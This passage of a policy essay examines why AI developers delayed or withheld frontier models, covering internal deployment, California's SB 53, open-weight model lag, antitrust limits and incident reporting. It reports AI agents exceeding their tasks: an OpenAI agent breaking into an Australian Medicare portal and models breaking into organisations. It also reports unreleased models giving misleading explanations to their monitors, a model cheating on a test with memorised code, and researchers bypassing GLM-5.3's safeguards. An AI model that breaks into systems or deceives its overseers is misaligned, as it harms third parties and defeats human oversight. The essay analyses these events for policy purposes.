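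Amodei said that the delay was not a response to any specific incident, although Anthropic had found in July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, that its models had broken into three organisations. His September essay had urged every developer to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. That is consistent with his statement about the delay if the attack changed his view of the general danger without giving Anthropic a particular fault to repair by January.

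Anthropic may also have missed its schedule. Scripps News reports that the company is setting up new computing systems that protect the weights better, and these may not have been ready in November. A critic on X, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), accused Anthropic of presenting a missed deadline as moral restraint. Even so, Anthropic could presumably have started on its older systems, so waiting for safer ones would still have been a choice.

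### Looking for public concern

Amodei has said more about public opinion than most executives in the industry. In June he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on how governments might keep up with AI. The Decoder reports that in the essay he called public concern justified and rejected the idea that the industry merely had a public relations problem. In September he wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would give people time to discuss it.

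These remarks are evidence that he takes public concern seriously, or at least wants people to think so. But his September essay first gives the two technical reasons that changed his mind, then presents time for public debate as a benefit of slowing down. He doesn't say that a poll, a protest or an election led Anthropic to postpone a model.

His second essay describes a less direct route, through employees. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. This is a rare first-hand account of how intermediaries can spread caution from one developer to another.

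It may also make Anthropic look better than it should. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates cite a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to recruits. A practice such as publishing risk reports is also much easier to copy than a six-week delay.

Fear of regulation doesn't explain Anthropic's behaviour well. According to *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei wants the government to be able to block both commercial releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. The companies Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett describe made concessions to prevent legislation, whereas Amodei asked for legislation when he announced his concessions. He may have expected Congress to act anyway and wanted to influence the result. Hakeem Jeffries, the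 House Democratic leader, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for a Democratic majority. The election could well have affected the essay's timing and requests, though it came too late to affect the training schedule.

There is less evidence about OpenAI. Altman's September message to staff about a possible joint slowdown did not announce a delay, and the pause later that month had a separate trigger.

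Public concern may still have mattered indirectly. A company that breaks into a stranger's network has more to fear when voters already distrust it, because prosecutors, legislators and customers are more likely to react. In the decision rule, distrust raises both *S* and the chance of incurring it. That kind of influence would leave hardly any trace in a statement or a timetable, so the lack of direct evidence doesn't rule it out, but nobody can show that any of these delays would not have happened without public concern.

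### Are voluntary delays cheap?

A sceptic would say these companies gave up very little. Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's pause, because they never saw the original date in November and won't see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. Meanwhile it launched Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its listing. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, told CNBC.

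The delay may not have slowed AI development much either. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The effect is much shorter than the six-week delay because Anthropic continues the rest of its research while it waits. He estimates that a separate rule, under which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, would have a larger effect. If Anthropic followed it for every new model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

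But a delay can set a company back against its rivals even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. Ortutay reports that Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay could erase most of the seven-week median lead on Epoch AI's index. Google didn't wait, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site hostile to Amodei's proposals.

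Some of the sacrifices would also be hard to fake. Rojas says Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that improve and run its models to safety and security work. Those employees would notice if the move didn't happen. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. The evaluators now working inside the company could in principle check the schedule too, although thezvi says developers have not given evaluators everything that employee-like access suggests.

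Holding back Mythos probably did more commercial harm than the training delay. The model was held back for four months, more than twice Epoch's median lead, and Amodei estimates that Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He offered that estimate in defence of the company, but a finished model that most customers can't buy certainly earns less than one they can. OpenAI accepted a similar loss when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

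Developers would fall less far behind their rivals if they all waited together. Amodei's second step would limit every company in democratic countries, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also proposed common limits. Critics see such limits as the companies' real aim. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules written for developers with many lawyers would let the established ones shut out newcomers. A company that sincerely feared its own models would also ask for common limits, so asking for them doesn't show whether the fear is sincere. Delays that a company accepts while its rivals carry on are better evidence of sincerity.

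By that standard, the most convincing cases are Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, because their developers withheld a finished or nearly finished model from paying customers. In both cases, the company's own test results explain the decision better than anything the public did. Each confidence rating below applies to the cause named in that row. The evidence for public concern as a separate cause is weak in all eight cases.

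| Case | What the developer held back | Best-supported cause | Intermediary | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | General release, for four months by Amodei's count | The model's hacking ability | Officials approved recipients but apparently didn't order the restriction | Fairly high |
| OpenAI's August pause | Some training, for about two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and the company's safety framework | None shown | High |
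| GPT-6 Astra | Full hacking ability, for all but a few testers | The framework's Critical level | Possibly the government, after the Fable 5 suspension | Fairly high |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and tool use for its most capable models, until 1 October | Failures to contain its agents | Possibly the government | High |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The release planned for October | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Employees | Moderate |
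| Meta's Muse | A release, for an undisclosed time | Safety and security concerns, on Zuckerberg's word | None shown | Low |
| Anthropic's next model | Pretraining, for at least six weeks | Protection of its weights | None shown | Moderate |
| Anthropic's general releases | New frontier models, with no end date | Inadequate misuse classifiers | None shown | Moderate |

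## What withholding a release leaves untouched

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, neither company deleted its model. A developer can still use a withheld model in its own work, which is known as internal deployment. Its competitors can keep building models with the same abilities. Companies may also become slower to admit faults if they expect to be punished for them. A delay may therefore do little to protect the people who pushed for it.

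### An unreleased agent in a Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions without a password, read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file.

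OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, so the known harm was small. But a ban on releasing the model would not have prevented that harm, because the agent needed only a task and an internet connection.

Unreleased models may also be harder to control than public ones. According to Business Today, the anonymous sources behind the 24 November report described the unreleased models as far more capable. IBTimes UK adds that some of them hid how they had reached their answers, or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

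A company could use that remark to defend a launch by arguing that a model is dangerous whether or not anyone can buy it. Anthropic apparently meant the opposite, because it added that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Either way, employees who want future models kept for internal use would protect the public from misuse by customers, but not from the model's own mistakes.

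### Which laws reach internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a risk report when it deploys a new model. It defines deploying as making the model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for developing or evaluating it. A developer could therefore use a model internally for a year without publishing a report on it. If public pressure persuades the company to cancel the launch, the public also doesn't get the report that would have described the model's dangers.

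The Act does cover internal use in other ways. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and how it reviews those risks before using a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks.

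The public can't read the summaries because lawmakers made them confidential and removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure rules, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Some secrecy is reasonable because a description of a model's weaknesses could help a thief. But it leaves reporters and investors with nothing to act on, and the office that receives the summaries has no power under the Act to stop the company from using the model.

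Illinois will require frameworks to cover internal use too, but only from January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The European Commission has said it won't apply the AI Act during tests unless a model escapes and affects the European market.

In October Anthropic confirmed that it was showing members of Congress a draft bill that goes further in one respect. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to block a model's release or use. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. "Use" seems to include internal use, because the draft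 expressly bars every other agency from suspending internal use.

The Medicare breach would have fallen far below that threshold. The draft would also prevent a repeat of the Fable 5 order, which the Commerce Department issued without going to a judge. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting, so some of the duties California imposes might disappear. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

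The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. If Congress defined deployment as California does, that power wouldn't cover a model that only the developer's staff use. Lori Trahan's revised version would at least add audit and disclosure duties for systems that help build their successors, and these systems mostly work inside the companies. The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would reach furthest by pausing the development of advanced AI.

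### How far rivals trail

Restricting one model also achieves less if people can soon get a similar one elsewhere. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so estimates of how far these models trail the frontier also show roughly how far China trails it.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its general capabilities index, up from its estimate of about three months the previous October (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and privately held tests and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's index, the gap would be nearly eight months.

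In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI had found gaps of 6 to 10 months in 2025. But it warned that the new result didn't show whether open-weight models would match the jump in ability that Mythos Preview had since made.

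The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the successor to its GLM-5.2, in August. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on at least one test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it built working attacks on part of Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, ran that comparison. A broader estimate from 16 October, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combines several tests and still puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models.

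These tests can also mislead because a model may remember the code it is tested on. The security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source software. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model might find fewer flaws in unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so this casts more doubt on how capable all these models are than on the gap between open and closed ones.

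### A delay of weeks and a delay of a year

If open-weight models trail closed models by four to seven months, they can't catch up during a six-week delay. Another closed developer might catch up, since the leading model usually keeps its lead for only about seven weeks, but that developer could still filter requests and ban users. If every closed developer waited a year, open-weight models would match the withheld models after four to seven months, and anyone could use those open-weight models for the remaining five to eight months.

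Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, by Amodei's count. GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities on some tests, appeared two months later. If Anthropic had waited a year to release Mythos, attackers would have had GLM-5.3 for about half that time.

A delay at the frontier would probably slow the followers a little, though this arithmetic assumes it wouldn't. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, but only if they have access to the stronger model. Chinese companies also sometimes delay their own releases. Abdullahi, in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, reports that Z.ai postponed publishing the weights to complete safety work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that the company first gave access to selected security partners.

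That safety work seems to have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. According to Kumari, they also altered the weights so that the model refused less often but kept most of its normal abilities.

Z.ai can't repair this now, because it can't recall the GLM-5.3 weights it has published. The Commerce Department got Fable 5 taken offline within hours because Anthropic controlled every copy that customers used. No official could do that to GLM-5.3. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework doesn't cover open models so far.

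### Why companies can't simply agree to wait

American antitrust law makes it risky for developers to agree to delay releases. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a joint decision to keep products off the market could well be one. Customers who thought the delay had harmed them could sue for three times their losses.

Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid on price, arguing that such bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful must take the argument to Congress. Agreements to delay can also hurt the public. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution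 controls, and they settled without admitting guilt.

The voluntary slowdown that Sam Altman mentioned to OpenAI's staff in September could therefore create legal trouble if rivals negotiated it privately. Each company may still decide independently to wait, and companies may lobby together for a law. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though a favourable answer wouldn't stop customers from suing.

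A statute could remove the obstacle by exempting safety agreements or by ordering every developer to wait, which would make an agreement unnecessary. The Sanders and Casar bill would order every developer to wait. But neither an American agreement nor an American statute would stop Z.ai from publishing weights in China.

### Does pressure make companies quieter?

A developer that reports a fault may face a subpoena, a lawsuit or a delayed launch, all of which it may avoid by keeping quiet. The Medicare case offers some evidence that this makes companies slow to report. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, but the company didn't tell Australia until 10 September. It emailed an address meant for public tip-offs, and staff noticed the message a day and a half later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the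 delay (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

Yet Australia's own systems had missed the breach, so OpenAI could probably have said nothing. It reported the incident when it was already under heavy scrutiny over Hugging Face, which may have prompted the review. Google kept its model's break-ins from the public for about seven weeks, until a newspaper asked about them. These cases give mixed evidence on whether companies disclose faults voluntarily, and nobody outside the companies can count the faults they never disclosed.

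Aviation has more experience of the problem. Denmark passed a law in 2001 that required air traffic controllers to report safety incidents, kept their reports confidential and protected them from punishment for most mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to about 980 in the first year, so controllers had evidently left many incidents unreported before. Because the law also made reporting compulsory, the increase can't be credited to the protection alone. Controllers also had much less money at stake than an AI company does.

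California has copied part of this approach. Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised summaries. A company can therefore report a fault without immediate publicity, but the Act doesn't guarantee leniency for the fault itself.

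California's Act also leaves out most near misses. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, or if the harm is catastrophic. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but the Medicare breach doesn't obviously fit that either. If the breach had counted, and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the company would have had to tell California by 27 August, two weeks before it told Australia. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that the Act doesn't define "discover", so even that deadline is open to argument.

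The maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million. If a report delayed a launch by one day, it would cost the company about $29 million, using the invented figure of $200 million a week. Anthropic's draft bill partly avoids this problem by requiring outside evaluators to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The developer could pay those evaluators, but not on terms that depend on what they find.

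### What a limit on release still achieves

Release limits are still useful. A company's staff can misuse an internal model or lose control of it, but there are only a few thousand of them, and the company knows who they are. A public launch gives the same abilities to millions of strangers, some of whom will want to rob a bank or shut down a hospital.

Limits also give defenders time, and even a few months matter to people repairing software that hospitals and banks depend on. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model, though this is Anthropic's account of its own programme.

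But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the repair reaches users, and publishing a repair can show attackers where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3 some repairs that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore gain less from a delay if they spend it finding flaws faster than they can deliver repairs.

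Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July attack, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't. That is a good reason to give defenders the strongest models first, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

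Withholding a model can also reduce the money available for the next one. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, so a long delay would reduce its income. The effect on research is less certain, because chips that aren't serving customers can train new models or run the withheld one on research tasks. Investors can also make up for the lost revenue for a while. But Anthropic still has to pay for the computing it has ordered, and it would struggle to raise enough from investors to cover that after a year without anything new to sell.
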